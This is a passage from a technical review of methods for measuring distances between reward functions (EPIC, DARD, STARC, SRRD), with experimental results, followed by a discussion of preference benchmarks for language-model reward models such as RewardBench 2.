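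The second method, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), finds the reward equivalent to R_A whose values are closest to those of R_B, and reports the distance between them. If the search could rescale both rewards, it could shrink both to almost zero and make any two look identical. NPEC therefore rescales only R_A, and divides the distance by R_B's distance from a reward of zero everywhere.

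This makes the distance depend on which reward comes first. For example, if an agent can only stay put in each of two states, shaping without discounting has no effect. Suppose reward A is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, while reward B is 1 in both. Halving A gives 0 and 1, which differs from B by 0.5 on average, but no rescaling of B brings its average difference from A below 1. NPEC is therefore 0.5 when A is rescaled and 1 when B is rescaled.

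NPEC is also hard to compute exactly in practice, because it requires a search over all possible shapings. Except in small tabular problems, the search has to use gradient descent (repeated small adjustments), which may stop before it finds the closest match.

Gleave and colleagues tested the methods on a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. For equivalent pairs of rewards, EPIC gave distances below 0.001. NPEC gave 0.58 for one such pair and ERC gave 0.56. On the same machine, 25 comparisons took 17 seconds with a quick version of EPIC, nearly two hours with a more precise version, 23 minutes with ERC and over eight hours with NPEC. Training policies on the five rewards, three times each, took about four hours.

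The precise version of EPIC called the reward functions about a billion times, which is practical for a short formula but would take a lot of computation for a large neural network. However, the tester has to choose only the coverage distribution and the number of samples, far fewer settings than a rollout requires.

ERC did better than EPIC in one case, which involved a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any running reward and any backflip reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave a lower distance when both rewards favoured movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues found ERC attractive in some circumstances because it is easy to implement, but advised against using it alone.

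Researchers still compare rewards over whole trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses TAC, which compares how a learned reward and the true reward rank a set of trajectories. The paper's environments have long tasks and continuous states, so training any policy took a lot of computation and finding the best one was infeasible. The paper describes TAC as a strong measure of alignment if the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough.

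### A test in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the results of training in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods. *Regression* fits the true reward's values, and the *preference* method learns from comparisons between short runs. The other two are versions of *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations while training a policy on it. One version uses only the state and the other also uses the action. All the data came from the true reward, so they contained no human error.

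They measured each reward's distance from the true one with three coverage distributions: runs of an agent that moves at random, runs of an expert, and a mixture in which the agent switches between the two. They also trained new policies on each reward, nine times each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below are calculated with the true reward, and closer to zero is better.

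| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
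| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The regression and preference rewards were close to the true reward and produced good policies in both mazes, while the AIRL rewards were far from it and produced bad ones. The AIRL reward that used actions had a distance of 0.776, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.20 with the true reward, so it tended, if anything, to be higher on steps where the true reward was lower.

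But the policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so testing only those policies would have missed the problem. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps those policies took, but not on the different steps taken by a policy trained from scratch.

These results are good evidence that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but the four learned rewards fall into two such distinct groups that almost any sensible measure should separate them. The results provide less evidence about whether EPIC can rank two good rewards. In the new maze, the preference reward trained a better policy than the regression reward, although it was further from the true reward. It also trained a better policy than the true reward did, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the best possible policy. Rewards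 saved at intermediate stages of learning provide some finer evidence, since their EPIC distance and regret rose and fell closely together.

EPIC also depended less on the coverage distribution than NPEC and ERC did. With EPIC, the state-only AIRL reward was 5 to 8 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was, across all three distributions. With NPEC, the ratio was 96 under random movement but only 2 under expert coverage, and with ERC it fell from 22 to about 1.5.

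Extreme coverage distributions did affect EPIC. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's EPIC distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, meaning the two were almost uncorrelated. This ranked it below the AIRL reward that used actions, which had a distance of 0.558.

### A reward built to defeat the test

Gleave and colleagues designed the reward in the last row of the table, Mirage, to make all three distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. The mirage is on the far side of the wall from the agent, so an agent moving at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does.

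Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.00005, about the same as the true reward's measured distance from itself. Under random coverage, the distance is 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. This is consistent with the regret bound, because expert coverage gives almost no weight to the steps that lead to the mirage, which makes K enormous. A tester can't calculate K without knowing where the best policy for the learned reward would go, and finding that out normally requires training that policy.

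The mixed distribution gave the right answer, a distance of 0.397. Its expert moves often took the agent around the wall, and its random moves then took it away from the goal, to where the mirage happened to be. If the mirage had been in a more remote place, the mixed distribution might not have covered it either.

Gleave and colleagues correctly say that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only for the steps that the test visits, but the methods test different steps. Training a policy searches for states where the learned reward is too high, and in this case the low returns in the original maze would have alerted a tester who used either of the two narrower distributions. EPIC checks a fixed set of steps and can find errors in places that a trained policy never visits. Using both seems sensible, and Gleave and colleagues recommend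 reporting EPIC alongside policy-based measures.

Other researchers have since adopted EPIC, mostly to benchmark algorithms and evaluate learned rewards. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* describes itself as the first work to use EPIC as an optimisation objective. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), on learning rewards from images, uses EPIC to compare rewards. Both papers use a simpler formula for rewards that don't depend on the action.

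### When there is no true reward to compare with

Every distance in the maze experiment was measured from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues make two proposals for cases where the true reward isn't available.

One is to build a *proxy*, a reward learned from an especially large set of human data, and compare other learned rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one reward to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. So if the proxy R_P is within ε of the true reward, then

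D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε

If a proxy reward is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is 0.10 from the proxy, the new reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. All the distances must use the same coverage distribution.

This is useful when the true reward exists but takes a lot of resources to evaluate. The makers of a benchmark could query it enough times to build a good proxy, which everyone else could then use instead. When the true reward exists only in people's minds, there is no obvious way to measure ε. More human data reduces the random error in the proxy, but it may not remove mistakes that most people make. A small distance from the proxy then shows only that a new reward resembles the proxy, not that it is close to the true reward.

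The other proposal, mentioned in the previous section, is to look for large clusters of similar models. By the triangle inequality, if two models are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the true reward. Comparing models can therefore prove that at least one is wrong, even when nobody knows the true reward, but it can't prove that either is right, because two identical models can both be wrong.

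Reward models can agree closely with each other and still be far from the true reward. Suppose each model's canonical reward is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the true reward, a bias that all the models share, and a small error of its own. If the shared bias has the same standard deviation as the true reward, and each model's own error has one-tenth that standard deviation, any two models have a correlation of 0.995 and an EPIC distance of only 0.05, but each is 0.38 from the true reward. Training hundreds more models and averaging them would remove the individual errors but reduce the distance from the true reward only from 0.384 to 0.383.

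The differences between a cluster's members are therefore much more informative than its size. If a model trained on demonstrations agrees with one trained on comparisons by different people, who saw different information, that is much better evidence than agreement among ten models trained on the same comparisons, because fewer biases could affect both of the first two models. Even then, the models may agree only on the steps that the coverage distribution includes.

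A cluster of similar reward models can still save work. Gleave and colleagues suggest examining one model closely with interpretability methods, which try to show what a model responds to. The regret bound can then extend some of the conclusions to its neighbours. Faults can also extend to neighbours. If one model is at least 0.38 from the true reward function, every model within 0.05 of it is at least 0.33 from the true reward function.

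## Which distance between rewards best tracks the cost of optimising the wrong one?

EPIC includes steps that no agent could take when it compares rewards, and its bound on regret is too loose to be very useful. Later researchers have tried to fix these problems, but they disagree about what a good distance should guarantee.

### Leaving out impossible steps

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD). It keeps EPIC's two stages, but uses a transition model, which predicts where each action leads, to choose the steps that go into the canonical form:

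C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

A is a random action, S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is a state it could reach from s'. EPIC instead draws its random states from the whole environment. Shaping still cancels because the second and third terms remove the potentials of s' and s, and the last term removes the average potentials they leave behind.

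The last term can still include impossible steps, because it pairs a state near s with a state near s'. For the delivery robot's step from the hall to the stairs, S' could be the locker and S'' the reception desk, and the robot can't move from one to the other in a single step. The paper acknowledges this but argues that such steps are much closer to possible ones than EPIC's are.

The researchers tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm must reach a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, then trained policies on each. These results use a coverage distribution generated by random movement.

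| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preference | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The hand-written reward in the second row equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and gives random noise on impossible ones. An agent never encounters the noise, so the reward is harmless, but on the balls task EPIC rates it as almost unrelated to the true reward. On the arm task, EPIC also puts the two learned rewards in the wrong order. It rates the preference reward as closer to the true one, although policies trained on it earned less than half as much as policies trained on the other learned reward.

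To check that impossible steps were the cause, the researchers trained another regression reward on data that included randomly assembled steps like those EPIC uses. This reward's EPIC distance was only 0.014 on the balls task and 0.027 on the arm task. These results are good evidence for their explanation, although they had designed the balls network's inputs to make such errors likely.

DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly on both tasks, but the differences between its distances are a poor measure of how much worse one reward is than another. On the arm task, its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82.3 to 32.8.

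DARD also works poorly when every step from a given state has almost the same reward. This can happen when a robot moves only slightly at each time step and its reward changes smoothly with position. DARD compares each step with its neighbours, so small errors in the learned reward can then be larger than the real differences. The researchers found this problem in PointMaze, the task on which Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC.

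### The worst change that a learned reward allows

The DARD paper doesn't prove any bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues instead started by deciding what a distance should guarantee, then looked for distances that guarantee it.

Suppose a robot makes a single choice between three options. Their true values are 0, 1 and 2, but the learned reward function assigns them 0, 2 and 1. If the robot picks the option with the highest learned reward, it gets a true value of 1 instead of 2, losing half of the range between the best and worst options.

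The true value can fall by more than this without any drop in the learned value. Suppose the robot already chooses option 3, which has a learned value of 1. An even mix of options 1 and 2 also has an average learned value of 1, so switching to the mix leaves the learned value unchanged. But the true value falls from 2 to 0.5, which is three quarters of the range. No change that avoids lowering the learned value would lose more.

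The bigger number matters because developers often start with a policy that already works fairly well and rarely train to the exact optimum. A bound that covers only optimal policies, like the one Gleave and colleagues proved, doesn't apply to the policies developers get before reaching that optimum.

Skalse and colleagues therefore consider every pair of policies. They call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

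J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return lost by changing from π₁ to π₂. The term in brackets is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that difference. If a distance is sound, a small value rules out a large loss.

A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and

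J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

If a distance is complete, a large value means that a large loss is possible. Completeness also requires the distance to be zero between two rewards that each give all policies the same value. U and L may depend on the environment, but not on the rewards.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues found a family of distances that are both sound and complete, which they named STARC (*Standardised Reward Comparison*). All of them are calculated using the same series of steps, which is easy to carry out by hand for a single choice.

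1. Canonicalise. Subtract the average from each set of values. The true values become −1, 0 and 1, and the learned values become −1, 1 and 0.
2. Normalise. Divide each set by its size. Both have a length of √2, so both end up with a length of 1.
3. Measure. The two sets of numbers now point in directions 60 degrees apart, and the straight-line distance between them is 1.

On this scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart and opposite rewards are 2 apart. EPIC's distance follows a similar formula but halves the result.

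Canonicalising takes more work in tasks with many steps because it has to remove both potential shaping and *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. An impossible result has no weight in the average, so removing S'-redistribution also removes any influence from impossible steps.

The simplest formula that does both is *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL):

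c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

S' is the random next state after taking action a in state s, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under a fixed policy π. The formula gives the expected gain in return from taking action a once and then following π, rather than following π from the start. The tester can use any policy, as long as it is the same for both rewards.

For example, in the office building from the first section, let π be the policy of using the locker from the hall and continuing to the desk from the stairs. Under the true reward, the hall has a value of 6 and the stairs have a value of 10, so the step from the hall to the stairs gets 0 − 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. Under the shaped reward, the values are 4 and 0, and the same step gets 7 − 4 + 0 = 3.

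| | True R | Shaped | Locker and bin swapped | Desk and locker swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall → stairs | 3 | 3 | 9 | −4.6 |
| Stairs → hall | −4.6 | −4.6 | −10 | 3 |
| Stairs → desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall → locker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall → bin | −6 | −6 | 6 | −10 |
| Distance from true R | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Worst loss, starting in the hall | 0% | 0% | 89% | 64% |

The plain Euclidean distance rated the shaped reward the worst of the three, but VAL correctly gives it a distance of 0. VAL also rates the locker–bin swap as slightly worse than the desk–locker swap, which matches the order of their worst losses. But a fully trained robot would lose nothing with the locker–bin swap and a third of the range with the desk–locker swap, so VAL ranks the two swaps in the wrong order for someone who cares only about the best policy in this one building.

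### How unique are these distances?

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also proved that, within one environment, any two sound and complete distances are *bilipschitz equivalent*, meaning each is always within constant factors of the other.

The reason is geometric. Each policy can be represented by a list of how often it takes each possible step, with later steps counting for less. Its expected return is the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards. Each policy is then a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in which return increases. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, increasing the return under one can't greatly reduce the return under the other. The worst loss therefore depends on the angle between the two directions,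 which every STARC distance measures in some way.

Skalse and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that it essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards. A constant factor can be large, and the theorems don't give values for U or L. Two distances that always stay within a factor of ten of each other can still rank two learned rewards differently. The result also depends on a definition of regret that considers every pair of policies. They acknowledge that this definition is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

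### The case against EPIC and DARD

EPIC isn't sound because it doesn't remove S'-redistribution. For example, suppose a robot has two buttons, and pressing either one turns a lamp green or red with equal probability. The true reward and the learned reward both give 1 for green and −1 for red. The true reward also adds 0.01 for the left button and subtracts 0.01 for the right, and the learned reward does the opposite.

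The robot can't influence the lamp, so only the buttons matter, and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. Yet with all steps weighted equally, their EPIC distance is only 0.01, because the lamp accounts for nearly all the variation in both. VAL averages out the lamp's contribution and gives the largest possible distance, 2. Shrinking the bonus for the buttons brings the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the learned reward still leads to the worst possible policy.

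This is consistent with the regret bound for EPIC, which is relative to the size of the reward values. A loss of 0.02 per press is small compared with 1. Skalse and colleagues instead compare the loss with the most that any policy could lose, and the robot loses that full amount. They argue that their comparison is the relevant one because the absolute loss depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

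This is right for a robot that will always have this lamp. But suppose an engineer rewires the lamp so that the left button always turns it green and the right button always turns it red. Both rewards now favour the left button, and the small EPIC distance is the better guide. Skalse and colleagues would recalculate the STARC distance with the new wiring, which is reasonable if the tester knows what it will be.

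EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a reward is zero except for one action in one state, which earns 1 if it leads to the first of two outcomes and 0.01 if it leads to the second. Another reward swaps the two amounts. Under both, the agent should take that action as often and as early as it can, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way in every environment. EPIC still gives a positive distance between them.

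Skalse and colleagues object that the last term of DARD's formula depends on both s and s' in a way that potential shaping can't, so the rewritten reward may not be equivalent to the original. They say it is unclear whether the two rewards even rank policies in the same order. They also note that applying the formula a second time can change the result again, which shouldn't happen if the first pass produced a standard form.

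They also prove that DARD isn't complete, using an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, yet DARD puts them a positive distance apart. The example is a little unfair because it includes impossible steps in the final comparison, while DARD's designers took the steps for that comparison from the environment. The missing regret bound is a more serious problem, since without it nobody can tell from a small DARD distance how much a policy might lose.

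### A test on 49,152 pairs of rewards

To test whether these arguments matter in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and created 16 pairs of random rewards in each. Random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they also moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 steps to get rewards at many different distances. This produced 49,152 comparisons.

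For each comparison they calculated the regret and 222 distances, then measured how well each distance correlated with the regret. The distances combined different canonical forms with different ways of measuring size, such as L2 (ordinary Euclidean length) and L1 (the sum of absolute values).

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| No canonical form, L2 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
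| EPIC, with likelier steps counting for more | 0.823 |
| VAL, L2 | 0.856 |
| DARD, best version | 0.861 |
| VAL, L1 | 0.873 |
| VAL without averaging over results, best version | 0.876 |

VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 cases where both used the same measures of size, but the random environments gave VAL an advantage. From any state, an action had a non-negligible chance of leading to only about 5 of the 32 states, yet all 32 had unrelated random rewards. So about five sixths of the steps that EPIC compared almost never happened, and their rewards were meaningless. Weighting the steps by their probability raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, more than half the way to VAL's 0.856 with the same kind of measure. The gap might be smaller in an environment where similar steps have similar rewards.

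The uniqueness theorem is little help in choosing between STARC distances. The 36 in the experiment are all equivalent according to the theorem, but their correlations with regret ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and the standard version of EPIC did better than some of them. The distance with the highest correlation isn't a STARC distance, because it leaves out the averaging that removes S'-redistribution. It beat the best STARC distance by only 0.003, but this suggests that the choice of how to measure size matters about as much as the theoretical guarantee.

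The experiment also measured regret only for the best policies. In the three-option example, this is the loss of a half, whereas the theorems cover the loss of three quarters. So the experiment tests whether STARC distances are useful for a purpose they were not designed for, and on the whole they are.

### Noisy estimates in a larger task

A computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly in a small environment, but in a large one the tester has to estimate the values V^π, usually with a neural network, and then sample random steps. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 numbers describing its state and 2 describing its action.

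| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | 0.897 |
| True reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 |
| Random reward | 1.378 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1.706 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be exactly 0 and the estimate is too high. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this is because the method adds up absolute differences, so noise always makes the distance larger. That can't be the whole explanation, since the last distance should be exactly 2 and the estimate is too low. Separate errors in the two canonical forms would explain both mistakes, because they would pull every distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

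They say the noise isn't a fundamental problem if one only wants to rank rewards. That is true here, but ranking gets difficult when the rewards are close. The reward with a second target still gave most of its weight to the original target, yet it looked almost as far from the true reward as a random one did. Nobody could use a number like 0.897 to decide whether a learned reward is safe to optimise.

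### When there is only a record of past steps

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC requires calculating V^π iteratively, which they say can take about as much computation as some of the training methods that direct comparison is meant to avoid. They somewhat overstate the problem. The policy is fixed, so the calculation doesn't involve searching for a better one, and Skalse and colleagues note that the tester can choose a policy, and even a separate environment, that makes the values easy to calculate.

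Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a tester often has only a record of steps and their rewards, such as a hospital's records of past treatment, and can't find out what another action would have led to. EPIC does badly with such records, as the previous section explained. DARD needs fewer of the missing steps, but it uses only steps close to each recorded one.

Their solution is the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD). It starts with four terms like those of EPIC and DARD:

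R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s' in the record, and S₂ is the set that follow s, leaving out states where the task ends. S₃ is the set of all states where a recorded step begins, and S₄ is the set of all states that follow them. The last term therefore depends on the whole record, as in EPIC, while the other two depend on states near s and s', as in DARD.

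The trouble is that these four sets of states can have different average potentials, so shaping no longer cancels. It leaves behind

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)].

Nyanhongo and colleagues add one more term to cancel each of these:

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₅ stands for the states that follow S₁, and S₆ for those that follow S₂. Shaping changes the first new term by γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁). The −γ²Φ(S₁) cancels the leftover potential of S₁, and the γ³Φ(S₅) cancels against the last new term, which changes by −γ³Φ(S₅) + γ²Φ(S₄).

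The final two terms need steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅. Many of those will be missing from the record, but some will be there because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄. The formula can therefore work with an incomplete record, although the cancellation is then only approximate.

Nyanhongo and colleagues proved limits on how much shaping can remain, relative to the size of the reward, when steps are missing. The limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. The proof assumes that the record has almost all the steps that follow naturally from one another. The comparison also favours SRRD, because it divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. SRRD's limit may therefore be half of DARD's more because its formula is longer than because it cancels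 shaping better.

### What the SRRD experiments measured

In the first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues took incomplete samples from two equivalent rewards in a 20 × 20 grid and a version of the bouncing balls task, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer sampled steps than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples never covered more than 10% of the conceivable steps, and EPIC did hardly better than correlating the rewards without first putting them in canonical form.

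This shows that SRRD gives fewer false alarms. But a measure that always returned 0 would give none, so a test also has to include rewards that really differ.

In the second experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues collected behaviour from several agents and derived reward functions for each agent using hand-written rules and three inverse reinforcement learning methods. They then used each distance to guess which agent a reward came from. For each reward, they found the most similar rewards whose agents were known and guessed the most common agent among them. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the four kinds of reward.

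| Task | No canonical form | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 73 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| Bouncing balls | 49 | 53 | 56 | 58 |
| Drone combat | 70 | 75 | 74 | 81 |
| StarCraft II (strategy game) | 73 | 74 | 75 | 77 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Atari game) | 68 | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| Robomimic (robot manipulation) | 82 | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 57 | 59 | 57 | 61 |

SRRD had the best average in every task and was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations of task and reward. Its lead was statistically significant over EPIC in 22 combinations and over DARD in 24. Most of the gains were modest, and they tended to be larger for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. Rewards from inverse reinforcement learning can differ in ways that potential shaping doesn't describe, and none of the distances compared here removes those differences.

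Identifying which agent a reward came from is also a different problem from predicting regret. Two rewards from the same agent could both reflect a habit of that agent that has no bearing on how well a new policy would perform. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does, but their main experiments don't measure regret.

SRRD also takes a lot of computation. If a tester draws 1,000 steps to compare and 1,000 state–action pairs for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations, while DARD and SRRD take on the order of a billion. These are simple operations on recorded numbers, but the difference weakens the argument that STARC takes too much computation.

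### Choosing a distance

The distances need different information, so a tester often can't choose freely between them.

| Distance | What the tester needs | Proven link to regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards that can score any step | Upper bound relative to the size of the reward, in any environment |
| DARD | The same, plus a transition model | None |
| STARC with VAL | The same as EPIC, plus an environment to sample from | Upper and lower bounds relative to the range of returns, in one environment |
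| SRRD | A record of steps and rewards | Upper bound |

On present evidence, VAL is the best choice for a tester with a simulator. It has the strongest guarantee, and it tracked regret better than the standard versions of EPIC and DARD in the only one of these experiments to compare all three. The L1 version seems a sensible default, although Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative rather than conclusive about which version is best. In a large environment, the tester should first measure the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it. The true distance is 0, so the result shows how much of any other measured distance could be noise.

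If the environment may change, one can calculate VAL in several plausible versions of it and take the largest distance. EPIC is a useful addition when nobody can list those versions, provided the learned reward gives sensible values for unfamiliar steps. If only a fixed dataset is available, SRRD is the natural candidate, but its main experiments didn't include a STARC distance, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost without a simulator.

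## How is a reward model tested against human preferences?

The distances in the last two sections compare a learned reward with another reward, usually the true one. Language models normally have no true reward to compare with, so developers test a reward model against judgements of particular answers.

A preference benchmark is a fixed collection of judgements about which answers to a prompt are better. Its makers gather prompts, have language models answer them, and then have people, programs or other language models judge the answers. The reward model scores each answer without access to those judgements. Its *pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

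*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One answer correctly says that it is acute and scalene. Three others call it obtuse, claiming that 80° is more than 90°. A reward model passes if it scores the correct answer highest, by any margin.

The choice of answers affects the result as much as the choice of prompts. If the rejected answers are obviously bad, almost any reward model will pass. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. They used answers from 20 language models, because a benchmark with answers from only one would give an advantage to reward models built on that model.

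### Why scores for different prompts can't be compared

As the first section mentioned, a reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question without changing its training loss. The same is true of its benchmark score, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt fix a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If we add a number c(x), which depends on the prompt x but not on the answer, to every score, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B stays the same:

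σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Two reward models that differ only by a constant added to the reward of every answer to a given prompt get the same score on every preference benchmark, but they can rank answers to different prompts differently.

| | Better recipe | Worse recipe | Better tax advice | Worse tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
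| Second reward model | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

One reward model might score the better of two pieces of tax advice above the better of two recipes, while another does the opposite. More comparisons between recipes, or between pieces of tax advice, would never show which model is right.

This does no harm when a system only has to choose among answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in reinforcement learning if the prompts stay the same, because c(x) adds the same average amount to the expected reward of every policy. In some training methods the constant disappears completely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with

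(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Subtracting the mean removes c(x).

The constant does matter to a developer who uses a reward model to filter training data. If the developer keeps only answers that score above 5, neither recipe would pass under the first model in the table, and both would pass under the second, including the worse one. Similarly, a chatbot whose average score is higher on recipes than on tax questions isn't necessarily better at recipes.

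Comparing scores across prompts requires a further assumption. One could assume, for example, that a particular language model's answers are equally good on average for every prompt, and subtract their mean score for each prompt. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) needed a numerical target for each answer, but their preference data had no absolute ratings. They centred each pair's targets on zero, giving every preferred answer 0.5 and every rejected one −0.5. Two excellent answers therefore get the same targets as two terrible ones. This may work well enough for training, but preference data can't show whether all pairs are equally good on average.

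Accuracy uses even less information than the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends on the differences between scores. Accuracy depends only on their order, so multiplying every difference by 100 would ruin the predicted probabilities without changing the accuracy.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first benchmark for reward models and became the most widely used. Each case had a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The prompts came from existing tests of language models.

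Several of the same researchers worked on its successor, RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers started with around 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 across six subsets. The last column of the table gives the scores of the best reward model in their 2025 results, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

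| Subset | Cases | What makes an answer right | Source of the labels | Best model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models that agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs, then a manual check | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution | Majority vote among models' solutions, then a manual check | 77.6 |
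| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | A language model with written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The way the answers were produced | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Manual check | 81.2 |

In Focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt. For instance, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong answer describes the environmental effects.

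Outside the Ties subset, each case has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so a case in Ties counts almost five times as much as a case in Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, averaged 79.5 but had the highest Math score in the table, 89.8. These scores are from 2025, and stronger language models have appeared since.

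Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Malik and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the new benchmark is harder, but some of the drop comes from its format, which requires the right answer to win three comparisons instead of one. A reward model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if they were independent. They aren't independent, because all three involve the same right answer, so the format alone would probably lower the score by less than 17 points.

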